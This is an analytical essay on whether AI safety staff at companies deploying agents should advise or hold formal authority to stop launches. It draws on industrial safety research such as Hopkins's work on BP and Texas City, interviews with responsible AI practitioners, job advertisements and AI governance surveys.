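The best comparison comes from university laboratories. *To Hive or to Hold?* (Huising, 2015) reports a two-year study of two groups of safety professionals who oversaw the same 71 labs with the same formal authority. Health physicists were responsible for radioactive materials, and biosafety officers for biological ones. The health physicists kept doing menial work with contaminated materials, which regularly brought them into the labs. They learned how each lab operated, and the researchers got used to them. The biosafety officers outsourced such work and mostly met researchers at annual inspections and training sessions.

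When a reorganisation gave researchers a way to complain to managers, they complained repeatedly about the biosafety officers and never about the health physicists. The biosafety officers eventually lost control of their area. Because both groups had formal authority from the start, Huising's study cannot show whether familiarity works without that authority. It does show that formal authority can fail when people barely know the person giving them orders.

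For an AI safety engineer, the equivalent chores might be reading an agent's failed conversations, writing its tests and taking a turn on the incident rota. An engineer who does these things would probably hear about a new payment tool when someone first suggests it. That would partly solve the problem of late consultation that AI ethics staff complained about, without changing anyone's formal powers.

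### What managers expect an adviser to do

An adviser can only steer decisions without formal power if managers accept this as part of the job. Van Wassenhove, Foussard and colleagues (2022), in *A qualitative survey of factors shaping the role of a safety professional*, explain this with role theory, the idea that people in a post act on what others expect of it. Regulation and company priorities shape what managers think a safety adviser is for. Managers convey this through instructions, feedback and small signs of approval, and the adviser adapts. In their study, regulation made managers keen to demonstrate compliance, so safety staff concentrated on that. A bank that hires an AI safety engineer mainly to satisfy an examiner may therefore get excellent documents but miss out on much of the other work the engineer could have done.

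The adviser's own judgement still matters. Ajslev, Møller and Nimb studied safety coordinators in Danish construction, a legally required post. The coordinators knew that others saw them as a "necessary evil", and they usually had no part in planning and design. They tried to offer solutions that let building continue, but felt obliged to stop unsafe work. They found it hard to be both "the policeman" and "the pleaser". A follow-up study, summarised by the Safety and Health Innovation Network, found that they deliberately switched between acting as challenger, ally and expert, sometimes over a single issue. A company that relies on this skill has to hire someone who has it.

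### Responsible AI staff who won support

Similar tactics have worked for AI. For *Strategies for Increasing Corporate Responsible AI Prioritization*, Wang, Datta and Dickerson (2024) interviewed 16 people at 13 companies between July and September 2023 to learn what had persuaded companies to take responsible AI more seriously. The companies were in fields including finance, healthcare and manufacturing, so they resemble ordinary deployers more closely than the technology firms in most of the AI ethics interviews do.

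One interviewee found that nothing worked better than pointing to other companies' failures. When a team wanted to collect as much data as possible, another told it that people would share more with a system that explained itself. Several paired numbers with stories of what had happened to users, though good numbers were hard to find. Some attached their request to a change the team was already making, such as a move to new hardware. They also built credibility slowly by being pleasant to work with, following up on emails and having their measurements ready when a team asked.

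An interviewee at a large manufacturer said their team tried to be "a steering wheel" and not "a gate" when it came to halting launches. The interviewee also bargained with paperwork, offering less of it to product teams that could show they were dealing with the problem. An interviewee at a social media company had persuaded teams to accept "time-boxes", in which they postponed deployment for a fixed number of weeks and had to show they were working on a fix. In effect, the adviser halts the launch through influence alone, and teams accept this because they know when the halt will end. But effort is hard to enforce, and it doesn't help users if the fix still fails when the weeks run out.

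These successes had drawbacks for the interviewees. The one who preferred steering admitted that the radical changes would never happen, and others described burnout. Outside pressure also helped them. All 16 mentioned the fear of bad publicity as a major motive, and nearly all mentioned legal compliance. An adviser who persuades a company by describing another company's scandal is using pressure that journalists created. Wang and colleagues studied what had worked, so we cannot learn from their interviews how often the same tactics failed.

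### Paperwork in place of safety

Critics can accept all these successes and still doubt that they are typical. Rae and Provan distinguish "safety work", the activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, from "the safety of work", the prevention of injury. A company can do a lot of safety work while people keep getting hurt.

In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma* (2019), Provan, Rae and Dekker examined the daily work of safety professionals. Much of it was administrative, social or meant to demonstrate safety to others, and the professionals often could not say what a task was for. They found it difficult to improve physical conditions within the organisation, and line management's objectives took priority over their advice when the two conflicted. These findings are awkward for the case for persuasion, because two of its best-known researchers found that ordinary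 practice looked much like the powerlessness AI ethics staff describe.

Other evidence suggests that many advisers lack the access they need to persuade management. In a French survey covered by the Safety and Health Innovation Network, 44% of safety professionals said they were excluded from management committee meetings, and only 2.5% felt at ease negotiating with management. The Australian researcher Pryor found that trusted advisers could influence strategy, but she said in AMSJ's *Safety professionals "not influential"* that this "doesn't happen often".

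A defender of advisers could reply that a right to stop launches would not reduce engineers' paperwork and might well add to it, because an engineer who blocks a launch has to document why. Some dull work is also worth doing, as the health physicists showed. Their chores took them to where the danger was, whereas a risk form can pass between two offices without either person looking at the agent. A form that requires the product manager to list every tool the agent can use, and leads the engineer to test them, is probably worth the time. These replies are fair, but they defend a well-designed advisory job, which the ethnography suggests many safety professionals don't have.

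### When the adviser or the ally leaves

Influence is also fragile, as AI ethics staff found when reorganisations moved their allies elsewhere. It ends when the adviser leaves, because a replacement has to earn the managers' trust from the beginning.

Some staff do make their influence last. *A Selfless Integrator or a Selfish Quasi-Professional?*, a study of 12 Italian hospitals, looked at people such as quality managers who work between executives and medical professionals. Some did it by sharing knowledge openly and connecting groups that would otherwise work apart. Others kept their knowledge opaque and became consultants in a narrow niche. The second approach may suit the adviser, but it is bad for safety because nobody else can check the work or take it over.

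A more dependable solution is to turn a personal success into a routine, as Daudigeos's safety managers did when they made themselves part of permits and design reviews. A design review continues after the manager who agreed to it has left. But if an agent cannot launch without passing the review, the adviser has moved from level 2 to level 3. Influence lasts longest when it becomes authority, which supports much of the case for seeking authority from the start.

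### Agents that change every week

Advisers take months to build trust with a product team, which can rewrite an agent's instructions in an afternoon. Suppose a retailer's safety engineer advises on 30 agents and each changes once a week. Discussing each change for half an hour would take her 15 hours a week, not counting testing, and she could do this only if the teams told her about every change.

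Provan suggests a way around this in the Safety of Work episode on influence. He distinguishes influencing a particular decision from trying to create conditions in which people decide well without the adviser. The retailer's engineer could persuade each team once that any new tool that can spend money or message customers needs a review, and that a set of safety tests should run after every change. The engineer would then go through the slow process of persuasion 30 times in total instead of 30 times a week.

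This fits "guided adaptability", an approach that Provan and others proposed in 2020. They argue that work always departs from the plan, so safety staff should stay close to the work and help people adapt safely. That approach seems well suited to agents that change constantly. Still, a team at level 2 is free to skip the tests when a deadline is near. It will do so less often if it respects the engineer, but she may never learn how often the tests are skipped.

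Persuasion works least well when an agent is already doing harm. At the insurer, 100 wrong payments a week come to about 4,300 dollars a day, so the company loses nearly 13,000 dollars if an adviser needs three days to prepare a case and get a meeting. An adviser whom the product manager has trusted for years might get the agent switched off with a phone call, but one who joined last month would probably have to prepare the case first.

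## The view that safety staff need independence and a right to stop

Safety specialists struggle to persuade a manager who gains by ignoring their warnings. Andrew Hopkins, a sociologist at the Australian National University who studies industrial disasters, thinks that many specialists in dangerous industries report to such a manager. He wants companies to give them a separate chain of command that ends at the chief executive. He based his argument largely on two accidents at the oil company BP, and he was a consultant to the US Chemical Safety Board for its investigations of both, according to *An alternate view on safety* (Furness, 2018).

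His evidence concerns engineers and process safety specialists, who try to prevent explosions, fires and large leaks. Few AI agents could kill 15 people in one accident. His argument applies to AI safety staff only to the extent that their companies have similar reporting lines and incentives.

### The reporting lines at Texas City

On 23 March 2005, too much liquid went into a distillation column at BP's refinery in Texas City. Hydrocarbons escaped and caught fire, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. *Texas City refinery explosion*, an opinion piece by the forensic engineer Brady, draws on an investigation report and traces who answered to whom.

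The refinery had a process safety manager who understood the danger and, after a 2000 incident at BP's Grangemouth refinery in Scotland, had co-written an article about weaknesses in the company's approach. But this manager could reach the site leader only through a health, safety and environment manager, who knew little about process safety and had little interest in learning. The only safety measure in that second manager's incentive scheme was personal safety, meaning injuries to individual workers.

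The process safety manager had no reporting line to head office either. BP had a corporate vice-president for health and safety, whose staff wrote standards for the refineries but had no role in checking whether anyone followed them. BP treated each site as a separate business, and head office mainly checked whether each site had met its cost-cutting targets. Over many years, the leaders at Texas City met their targets by avoiding spending on maintenance and training and by cutting staff, especially supervisors.

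In the introduction to *Risky Rewards*, their book on bonuses, Hopkins and Maslen see the focus on personal safety as the essence of the problem. A refinery can have fewer falls and finger injuries while an explosion becomes more likely, because the hazards are different. A company that deploys agents could make a similar mistake if its safety report counted rude replies to customers and nobody counted payments made without proof.

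Coppack, writing in a risk management magazine, describes a deep gap between how BP's board and senior managers saw the company's risks and what the investigations found, even though BP consistently received top ratings for accountability.

### From the explosion to a separate reporting line

Hopkins starts from the premise that someone usually knows about the warning signs before a disaster, but that word of them fails to reach leaders who are able and willing to act. At Texas City, the process safety manager knew of the danger but could not get the message past the next level of management.

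He then argues that the manager who hears the warning is badly placed to judge it because they also answer for output and cost. *How do organizational structures impact operational safety?* (Monteiro, Hopkins and Frutuoso e Melo, 2020) describes this problem at BP before its 2010 oil well blowout in the Gulf of Mexico. Engineers took proposals for better practices to a local line manager, who immediately weighed them against production. No senior engineer assessed the proposals on their technical merits, so the manager could dismiss them too easily. This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The same manager sets the engineers' goals and appraises their results, and most people want their boss's approval, so engineers come to rate a serious risk as moderate.

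The third premise is that a chief executive cannot solve this by asking questions. In *Flixborough 50 Years On*, Hopkins told Kerin that boards rely on executives and executives rely on subordinates, who are under enormous pressure to say that all is well.

If those premises are right, the specialists need a reporting line that bypasses the business managers. In the same interview, Hopkins proposes separate engineering or risk functions, each headed by someone who reports directly to the chief executive. The specialists would still work inside the business units, but more senior people in their own function would appraise them, and they could not earn bonuses for production, profit or cost reduction.

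This gets a warning heard, but it doesn't give anyone a right to stop. A chief executive can listen carefully to the head of safety and go ahead anyway. The case for a right to stop also depends on the premise that some decisions should not belong to a person who also answers for the schedule. The board that investigated the 2003 loss of the space shuttle Columbia applied this premise when it recommended that NASA set up a technical authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost, as Monteiro and colleagues recount. This authority alone would own the technical requirements and grant exemptions from them, and it would independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. That is close to level 4 on the four-level scale. BP moved partly in this direction after 2010, when it gave its new safety function "defined intervention rights" in technical and operational matters.

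### A second oil company

One could object that Hopkins explains disasters after the fact. Almost any company that has had a disaster will have a flaw in its organisation chart, but so will many companies that haven't had one. Monteiro and colleagues partly address this with fieldwork in 2016 and 2017 at an unnamed oil and gas company, where they could watch ordinary decisions.

The safety manager of each operating unit reported to the head of that unit. A dotted line also connected the manager to the corporate safety department, but in practice it was used only to pass on information. The company had reorganised human resources at about the same time, and each unit's HR manager reported to head office, so HR managers were more independent of the business than safety managers were.

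The company's senior engineers wrote the technical standards, but each unit could exempt itself from them. One new standard required drilling crews to separate the gas from the fluid coming out of a well on certain jobs. The contract supplied only a limited number of flares for burning off that gas, and one unit decided to release it into the air instead. Its own team did a simple risk assessment, consulted none of the engineers who had written the standard, and relied on workers with portable gas detectors. The unit approved three such exemptions in two months. On one job, nobody monitored the gas, and a cloud of it formed and ignited two hours after work began, severely injuring two operators.

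Another case in the study turned out better, but it complicates Hopkins's argument because the safety expert involved had no right to stop work. Two senior leaders asked this corporate expert to look for bad practices in maintenance. The expert found that crews were removing bolts from pressurised pipe joints under a procedure that left out important requirements of the industry standard. The leaders suspended the practice at once, although this badly disrupted their schedules. Monteiro and colleagues reply that this happened only because these particular leaders had gone looking for bad news, and that the units' own safety managers had accepted the procedure without question. That seems fair, but someone who thinks safety staff can rely on persuasion could also cite this case.

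The study did not include a centralised company for comparison, and the researchers accept that decentralised companies may also produce safe outcomes. It is good evidence of how dotted-line reporting can fail, but it does not reliably show how often this happens.

### Teams that avoid review

Product teams have a reason to keep their work away from anyone who can veto it. At the oil company, this was easy to do. Two of its production facilities each lost a backup pump from a safety system. Under company policy, anything that altered the risk counted as a "change" and needed a risk analysis. One facility called the missing pump a change, did the analysis and paid for a temporary replacement system. The other decided it was not a change and ran for almost two months with no extra protection, until the regulator shut it down. Staff in the operating units also "shopped around", asking another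 safety department if they disliked the first one's answer.

The best reply to the objection is that these teams were avoiding people who could only advise them, so taking away the veto would not end the avoidance. Avoidance probably does get worse when a review may end in refusal, but the case doesn't show by how much.

The facility could skip the analysis because it had the right to decide for itself what counted as a change. A company can take that right away more easily with an agent than with a pump. The insurer could set its release software to block any new tool, higher payment limit or rewritten instruction until the safety engineer signs off. The product team would then have to get around the software, which is harder than ticking the wrong box on a form. Nobody has tested whether this is enough, and a team could still build its agent on another system that the engineer doesn't know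 about.

### Structure and safety culture

In *The Use and Abuse of “Culture”*, Hopkins (2018) defines culture as "the way we do things around here" and argues that managers can change what people do far more easily than what they believe. Beliefs tend to follow actions. Few drivers used seat belts until they faced fines for not doing so, and most people now think belts are a good idea. Companies often respond to an accident with a campaign to change their employees' values, but Hopkins thinks they should start by changing what employees do.

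His example of a structure that created a culture is a railway. An inquiry into a fatal crash near Sydney in 1999 found that a culture of punctuality had encouraged drivers to speed. Senior managers received punctuality figures twice a day, drivers faced sanctions for running late, and many staff worked solely on keeping trains on time, so a safety poster would have had little chance of changing the culture.

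Hopkins's *Organising for Safety* (2019) makes the general case that decentralised companies let profit and production come before safety. The book also shows organisation charts from the time of a disaster alongside the charts that replaced them, according to SafetyAtWorkBlog's *Hopkins challenges safety culture advocates to look at structure* (2019).

Hopkins's main success story is BP. After the Gulf of Mexico blowout, it put a safety and operational risk manager on the management committee of each regional business. That manager reported to a more senior manager in the same function, and the head of the function reported to the chief executive. Local safety managers could therefore oppose the head of their business without risking their careers. One of them told Hopkins, unprompted, that "structure builds culture".

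Hopkins told Kerin that the new design led to a significant improvement in process safety, though he gave no figures in the interview. It is also hard to credit the design alone, because the blowout had nearly destroyed BP and its frightened leaders might well have made it safer under any structure. Hopkins says that leaders build these structures because of public outrage, financial losses and the threat of prosecution, and that companies tend to slip back into their old ways once memories fade. When Furness asked what a safety specialist could do without support at the top, Hopkins answered, "It's hopeless", and suggested quitting. So the independence he recommends still depends on the chief executive's goodwill. He finds the same weakness in advisers who rely on a friendly manager, although it is harder for a chief executive to abolish a whole function than for a product manager to ignore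 an email.

### Who owns the risk when a specialist can refuse

Many safety researchers fear that managers will stop worrying about a risk once a specialist can veto it. But the site leader at Texas City owned every risk at the refinery and still paid little attention to this one. The second oil company also held its managers accountable for risk, and Monteiro and colleagues think this policy helped to reduce its safety experts to advisers. These cases show that managers in sole charge of a risk may still neglect it, but not that they stay careful once somebody else has a veto.

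In *What's wrong with Boeing's approach to culture change*, Hopkins (2025) suggests that any written concern from an employee of the aircraft maker should go automatically to the employee's supervisor, a more senior manager and a corporate safety centre. The centre would have "real authority", and its head would report to the chief executive. The supervisor would have to answer every report and say what will happen next, and the centre would check whether the answer is good enough. Managers would still be responsible for fixing problems but could not bury them. Hopkins adapts these ideas from research on organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, but he reports no trial of the whole scheme.

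The insurer could easily copy this. The product manager would have to reply in writing to the finding about the eight unproven claims before the engineer made a decision. After launch, wrong payments would come out of the product manager's own budget, which would give him a reason to care about errors even if someone else signed the release.

### Speed and access to information

Central control can be slow. Monteiro and colleagues accept that senior managers become overloaded when every decision goes up to them, which is one reason large companies decentralise. In the second part of their study, they propose keeping the specialists based in the operating units but having them report through an independent line to the top of the company. Someone on site can then decide most questions the same day. BP's structure shows that a large company can organise itself this way, but it doesn't show how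 quickly BP then made decisions.

The cost of a delay also depends on what the delay prevents. If the insurer's true error rate is 1%, the agent wrongly pays out 15,000 dollars a week and saves 40,000, so each week of waiting costs the company 25,000. At 4%, each week of waiting saves the company 20,000. The safety engineer doesn't know which rate is correct. A week's halt is easiest to justify if she spends it testing the agent on more old claims, and very hard to justify if nobody reviews the agent during that week.

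Hopkins's rule on bonuses makes this problem a little worse. An engineer who can't earn a bonus from the agent's savings loses no money by delaying it, and people will blame her far more readily for a bad launch than for delaying a good one. Someone has to weigh the risks of a launch against the savings lost by delaying it, and Hopkins gives that job to the chief executive. This works for a few large disputes a year but would not work for 30 agents that change every week, so the engineer's right to object would need limits, such as a deadline after which her objection lapses unless she has taken it to her own superior.

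Another objection is that people may stop telling things to a specialist who often says no. There is better evidence for answering this objection than the others. The health physicists in Huising's study had formal authority and still kept the researchers' trust. A specialist who stays close to the work can therefore have both authority and access to information, which supports the plan to place safety staff inside operating units.

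Under his Boeing scheme, Hopkins would also pay at least $1,000 every three months to the author of the most useful report, and would guarantee that nobody suffers for making one. An AI safety engineer has another advantage, since the company can let her read an agent's logs without asking the product team. She could see what the agent had done, but she would still depend on colleagues to learn what they plan to build.

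### Separating configuration from approval

Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, applies a similar idea to agents. When a company gives an agent a task, whoever configures the agent gains power over how the task is done. That person chooses the agent's objective, limits its actions and controls the records it consults to check whether it may act. Companies often keep careful lists of which employees may approve a payment, while engineers, buyers and vendors settle an agent's permissions informally.

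Shariff argues that the people who control an agent's design should not be the ones who benefit most when nobody examines it. He recommends oversight by a board risk committee, internal audit or an outside firm. He notes that this would limit the power of chief information officers, whose job he has a professional interest in holding.

Shariff also proposes a check by three people, though for a narrower purpose than approving a launch. His framework scores the gap between who is supposed to make a decision and who really makes it. Before anyone uses the score to set an agent's permissions, a business manager must confirm that the written policy is current, an engineer that the data are complete, and someone from compliance, audit or risk that the intended use is proportionate. Each can spot an error that the others would probably miss. Shariff says he has not tested any of his measuring methods,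 so the proposal rests on reasoning alone.

At the insurer, the product manager sets the agent's instructions and expects credit for saving 40,000 dollars a week in handling costs. If the wrong payments came out of a different budget, then at an error rate of 4% the company would lose 20,000 dollars a week while the manager's report still showed a saving of 40,000. He would have little reason to look for missing proof of loss, and under Shariff's principle he could not approve his own configuration.

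The level 3 arrangement is also flawed under this principle, because the head of claims, who can overrule the safety engineer, probably has a cost target too and benefits from the same saving. Shariff would presumably want the appeal to go to someone outside the claims department, and Hopkins would send it up the engineer's own reporting line. Either change would keep her at level 3 but give her a much better chance of a fair hearing.

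The three checks would also help if the insurer extended them to launches. A claims manager could confirm that company policy requires proof for every payment. An engineer could confirm that the 400 test claims included difficult ones and that nobody had removed failed runs. A risk officer could then ask whether an agent with this error rate should be paying money or only preparing claims for a person to approve. But every significant change would take up three people's time, and each person who signs the form may assume that the other two have looked properly.

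### Duties that grow with the number of people affected

Hopkins writes about companies large enough to have a chief risk officer. A shop with 12 employees can't afford a separate safety function, let alone one with its own ladder of promotion. A security practitioner's 2026 forum essay tries to deal with this by setting duties according to how many people a system affects each week:

- Below 1,000 people, the company names one part-time owner who has authority to halt a deployment and can call on a second-line reviewer when needed.
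- From 1,000 to a million, it has a named function with full-time staff in proportion to its scale, organised on the three lines model that US bank regulators adopted for financial models.
- Above a million, the owner, the validator and the internal auditor are fully independent of one another, and the company staffs them against a published target ratio.

The insurer handles 5,000 small claims a week. If each comes from a different person, the insurer falls in the middle group and needs a full-time function, which would probably satisfy the safety engineer at first. But the essay mentions authority to halt only for the smallest systems, though the author may well have assumed that larger functions would have it. Under a literal reading, a part-time owner at a small insurer with 900 claims a week could stop the agent, while the full-time engineer at the larger insurer might only be able to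 challenge it. The three lines model doesn't settle whether the second line may block a launch, so the larger insurer would have to grant that power explicitly.

The number of people affected is also only a rough guide to danger. Under the essay's thresholds, an agent that sorts 900 cancer referrals a week would need only a part-time owner, while one that recommends socks to two million shoppers would need three independent teams. A company could correct for this by moving an agent to a higher group when its mistakes are severe or hard to reverse. The essay offers no evidence for its thresholds, so they are best read as a starting point for debate.

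The proposal at least makes a right to stop practical for small firms, since it takes a few hours of somebody's week. Independence is harder to provide. In a firm of 12, the part-time safety owner may well be the person who built the agent, a combination Shariff warns against. A direct line to the chief executive is easy to arrange in a firm that size, but it also achieves less, because the chief executive is often the one who wants the launch. The cheapest remedy is probably to give the right to stop to a colleague who doesn't work on the agent, and to pay an outside reviewer for the few changes that let the agent spend money or contact customers, though the colleague would still have to refuse the person who pays her salary.

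## What job advertisements and surveys show about rank, mandate and decision rights

Most safety staff probably don't have the right to stop an AI system. In a survey published in February 2026, 58 of the 285 organisations that answered, about 20%, said their most senior AI governance post or committee could veto or approve AI systems. Most of the rest described an advisory role or something weaker. The figure has several problems, and most other surveys covered rank, reporting lines or responsibility, which are only loosely related to authority. Job advertisements are useful because they record what an employer wanted before anyone had done the job.

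Very little of this evidence is about people titled "AI safety engineer". It mostly covers staff in responsible AI, privacy, AI governance and security.

### Early advertisements for responsible AI jobs

Rismani and Moon (2023), in *What does it mean to be a responsible AI practitioner*, analysed 79 advertisements that employers in North America and Europe posted between March 2020 and March 2022. They also interviewed 14 people who held such jobs. Nearly half of the advertisements were for researchers, with 24 in technical roles and 14 in law, philosophy or social science. Another 10 were for data scientists, eight for engineers and four for policy analysts. Only seven were for managers and four for directors.

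The eight engineering jobs come closest to AI safety engineering. The engineers would build tools to test AI systems for bias, safety and other problems. Employers wanted experience in software and machine learning, and few asked for good communication skills. This suggests that the engineers would produce test results and leave others to argue about them.

In most of the other occupations, arguing was a large part of the job. Legal and social science researchers would act as go-betweens for the research, product, policy and legal teams. One interviewee with policy duties said they had to be "brave" and keep challenging the status quo for a long time. Managers had to win over colleagues, and employers also wanted them to be good at removing "potential blockers to success".

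Even the directors' duties were to set a strategy, put ethical principles into practice and build the company's expertise. None of these duties includes a right to refuse a launch. But Rismani and Moon were writing a guide for educators and recruiters, so they sorted the text by duties, skills and qualifications and did not look specifically for decision rights. They could easily have filed a line about signing off launches in one or two advertisements under a broader category.

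### AI duties added to privacy jobs

By 2025, many employers were adding AI to jobs that already existed. For *Who Governs Data in the AI Era?*, Yener, Hassan and Bashir (2026) collected 2,254 US job advertisements from LinkedIn and Indeed between June and August 2025. They kept the 1,143 that had a privacy-related title and described privacy duties. They used software to count terms such as laws, certificates and skills, and to group the advertisements into 18 themes by vocabulary.

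Artificial intelligence came up in 51% of the advertisements, but only 68 job titles, about 6%, included "AI". Some of those titles were plainly for existing jobs with an added AI duty, such as "Global Privacy Counsel, AI Governance". The two themes most specific to AI, risk monitoring and legal governance, together made up less than 6% of the advertisements. Most of the AI language appeared in advertisements for ordinary compliance, legal and data jobs.

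Yener and colleagues warn against concluding that AI governance is not a separate occupation. They searched only for privacy jobs, so their sample could not include an advertisement for a head of AI safety with no privacy duties. They also had no comparison group of other professional jobs. Half of all advertisements for US office jobs may have mentioned AI that summer, in which case the 51% would be weak evidence about privacy staff in particular.

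The study shows that many companies give AI work to someone who already has another job. That person may have little time to test an agent, but may also bring some authority from the older job. A privacy lawyer who can delay a launch that breaks data protection law can presumably delay an agent that leaks customer records. But she may have no say over an agent that pays insurance claims without proof, because that isn't a privacy problem. So a safety employee's authority could depend on the kind of harm an agent might cause.

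Employers in this sample also wanted people who could persuade others. Communication had 1,030 mentions, collaboration 856 and leadership 784, compared with 107 for privacy impact assessments and 96 for Python. This only weakly supports the view that advisers work through influence, because employers ask nearly everyone for communication skills, and Yener and colleagues caution that some of these requirements may be standard or aspirational language.

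Taking on more duties does not necessarily bring a higher rank. Yener and colleagues cite research on corporate security staff at four Australian organisations, who could not be promoted beyond a certain level and remained specialists with little access to executives.

### What can be read from an advertisement

Neither study recorded reporting lines or who could refuse a launch, so the wording of individual advertisements is the only guide. Verbs such as "advise", "support" and "partner" suggest level 1 or 2 on the four-level scale. "Approve" and "sign off" suggest level 3, and "block" suggests level 3 or 4, depending on who can reverse the decision.

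The three bank advertisements introduced at the start show how little this sometimes settles:

- The "advisory support" that Deutsche Bank's head of AI safety provides points to level 1 or 2, in spite of the title.
- The other bank's AI engineering safety lead sets standards for coding agents and writes escalation paths. Whoever drafts an escalation path can at least propose who gets the last word in a dispute, which could be worth a good deal. If product teams are free to ignore the standards, though, the job is still at level 2.
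- Citi's AI security specialist has to secure agents. This could mean anything from writing guidance to cutting off an agent's access, so it doesn't fit any one level.

Three advertisements from banks are far too few to estimate how common any of this is, and they give no information about retailers or hospitals. Even a larger set would only describe the people employers hope to find, and a company may hire someone else or change the job afterwards. Advertisements also rarely explain who can overrule a refusal. A company may set out the right to stop in an internal risk policy without mentioning it to applicants, so its absence from an advertisement is weak evidence that it doesn't exist. Impressive verbs may also exaggerate the job's authority, because employers want the job to sound important.

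### A survey that asked about vetoes

The February 2026 survey included direct questions about authority. For *Where Are the AI Governance Roles?*, Frimpong and Botchey (2026) spent seven months compiling a list of organisations from company websites, job sites, annual reports and press releases. They emailed senior managers who worked on technology, data, risk or innovation and encouraged them to pass the questionnaire on to other suitable people (snowball sampling).

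The survey covered 351 organisations, including 68 banks, insurers and other financial firms, 43 public bodies, 34 retailers and 31 healthcare or pharmaceutical organisations. Only 26 were in telecommunications or technology. About 73% already used AI, and another 14% planned to within 18 months. These organisations are much more like ordinary deployers than the technology companies in the AI ethics interviews are.

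The survey asked how much decision-making authority the highest AI governance role had. The levels in the last column are an approximate translation into the scale used here.

| Answer | Organisations | Share of the 285 that answered | Nearest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: can veto or approve AI systems | 58 | 20% | 3 or 4 |
| Moderate: advisory but influential | 113 | 40% | 2 |
| Low: documentation and compliance only | 56 | 20% | 1 or 2 |
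| Very low: symbolic | 39 | 14% | 1 |
| Not sure | 19 | 7% | unknown |

The 20% figure depends on the denominator. The 58 organisations with a veto are 17% of all 351 organisations. But the published results imply that 137 organisations had no formal AI governance role and 214 did. If all 58 vetoes belonged to those 214, the share would be 27%. At least 52 organisations must have described the authority of a role that, by the researchers' count, they did not have. Some may have been thinking of an informal arrangement or a post not on the survey's list.

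Frimpong and Botchey's search method probably raised the figure. They searched for phrases such as "responsible AI lead" and "AI governance committee", and an organisation could make their list by recruiting for such a role. A retailer that had published nothing about AI governance was much less likely to be included. The share among ordinary companies is therefore likely to be lower, though nobody can tell by how much.

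"Can veto or approve" is also a vague answer. It could describe a committee whose refusal is final or a manager whom the head of sales often overrules, and it doesn't specify whether the veto covers an agent that is already running. Because the question was about the highest role, the veto may belong to a vice-president while the engineers who test the agents have no authority, so 20% is almost certainly too high a figure for those engineers.

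### Rank and reporting lines in the same survey

Frimpong and Botchey give the share of organisations with each role by region. Those shares work out to 99 of the 351 organisations (28%) with a responsible AI lead and 93 (26%) with an AI governance committee or ethics board. Forty-five had an AI risk or compliance officer, 39 a chief AI officer, 23 an AI ethics officer and eight an algorithmic auditor. An organisation could have several of these. Responsible AI leads were most common in North America (41%), and committees in Asia-Pacific (39%).

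Titles are again a poor guide to rank. Although 39 organisations had a chief AI officer, only 22 placed their highest AI governance role among the top executives, so at least 17 of the 39 must have placed it lower or given no clear answer. Among the 284 organisations that answered the seniority question, the most common rank was vice-president or director (33%), followed by senior manager (20%) and manager (17%). Another 15% had a committee with no formal leader, which may leave no specific person to refuse a launch between meetings.

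The answers about reporting lines are more worrying, because the most common was "not sure", from 79 of 282 organisations (28%). The respondents were senior managers who were supposed to take part only if they understood how their organisation governed AI. If these managers don't know who the head of AI governance reports to, a product manager and a safety engineer who disagree about an agent may not know where to take the dispute.

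Among those who did know, the most common answer was the chief risk officer, named by 17% of all 282. Heads of information or technology came next, followed by human resources executives, both at 11%. The board and the chief executive each had about 10%, so roughly a fifth of the organisations had something like the direct line to the top that Hopkins recommends. These may or may not be the same organisations as the fifth with a veto, because Frimpong and Botchey did not publish the two answers together.

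About 64% of the roles also had a wide mandate, combining several functions such as strategy, ethics, audit, risk and staff training, and another 12% were mainly about AI strategy. Someone whose job is both to help the company adopt AI and to judge whether a particular agent is safe has some of the same conflict as the product managers. Staffing also varied. About 47% of the organisations that answered had a team of at least two people, 20% spread the work across other teams, and 8% had nobody assigned to it.

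### Four profiles of AI governance

Frimpong and Botchey then used cluster analysis, a statistical method that groups similar cases, to sort the organisations by their roles, authority, resources and a few other measures. They chose four groups because four were easy to interpret, and they present them as a rough typology:

- *Institutionalised governance* (79 organisations) has formal roles with more authority and staff.
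- *Operational governance* (113) has working roles with moderate authority but weak support from the top.
- *Symbolic governance* (87) has little authority and few resources.
- *Governance absence* (72) has no formal roles.

The groups are less distinct than their names suggest. Only 58 organisations in the whole survey had a veto, so at least 21 of the 79 in the top group did not have one. An organisation can therefore have formal roles, a proper team and senior support, and still employ people who can advise but not veto. The "symbolic" label is also misleading, because about two thirds of the organisations in that group had no formal role and so can't have created one for show.

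Each organisation also rated the maturity of its own AI governance from 1 to 5. Those with no formal roles gave themselves an average of 2.9, compared with 2.6 for the operational group and 1.9 for the symbolic group. This may be because companies with nobody looking for problems find few of them, or because some of these companies hardly use AI and feel they need no more governance than they have. In either case, a company's rating of its own AI governance is poor evidence of whether anyone there can stop an agent.

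### Complaints about mandates and seniority

The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* is older but has more detail on which teams handle AI governance. Its data come from a survey of more than 670 people in 45 countries in spring 2024, before most companies had agents. Privacy teams had primary responsibility for AI governance in 22% of organisations, and legal and compliance teams in another 22%. IT followed with 17%, data governance with 10%, ethics and compliance with 6%, and security with 5%.

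The reporting line mostly followed from that choice. Overall, 23% of the most senior AI governance employees reported to the head of legal, 17% to the chief executive and 14% to the chief information officer, who runs IT. Where a legal and compliance team led the work, 56% reported to the head of legal. Where IT led it, 43% reported to the chief information officer. Few companies had a department devoted to AI governance, and most extended a chain of command they already had. This is quick to set up, but an AI safety employee in the IT department may have to ask the head of IT to stop one of IT's own projects.

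Which department handles AI governance can also depend on one executive. At the recruitment company Randstad, this work moved gradually from IT to privacy and compliance after the chief technology officer left.

Respondents complained more about how companies had defined the work than about hostility to it. Only 10% reported a lack of board support, but 35% said AI governance was missing from the senior levels of their organisation, and 44% said the lack of a clear mandate made it hard to report on their work. A board can support AI governance in general without deciding who may refuse a launch. Setting up an AI governance committee doesn't necessarily settle that either, since 41% of the respondents who complained about an unclear mandate already had one.

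About 64% also considered their AI governance budget insufficient, and only 18% thought it was enough. Where privacy or legal teams led the work, two thirds of the budgets were below $100,000. If those budgets had to cover salaries, they could not pay one person the median salary in the US privacy advertisements, about $135,000.

Confidence in compliance did not always rise with the rank of the person in charge. Where the most senior AI governance employee was a senior vice-president, 71% of respondents were confident that their organisation could comply with the EU's AI Act. Where that person was a top executive, the figure was 52%, the same as the average. The *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* suggests that top executives tend to hold the job by default in companies that are just starting out. That seems plausible, and it means that comparing ranks partly involves comparing new programmes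 with established ones. The figures also measure confidence in legal compliance, which is very different from the ability to stop an agent.

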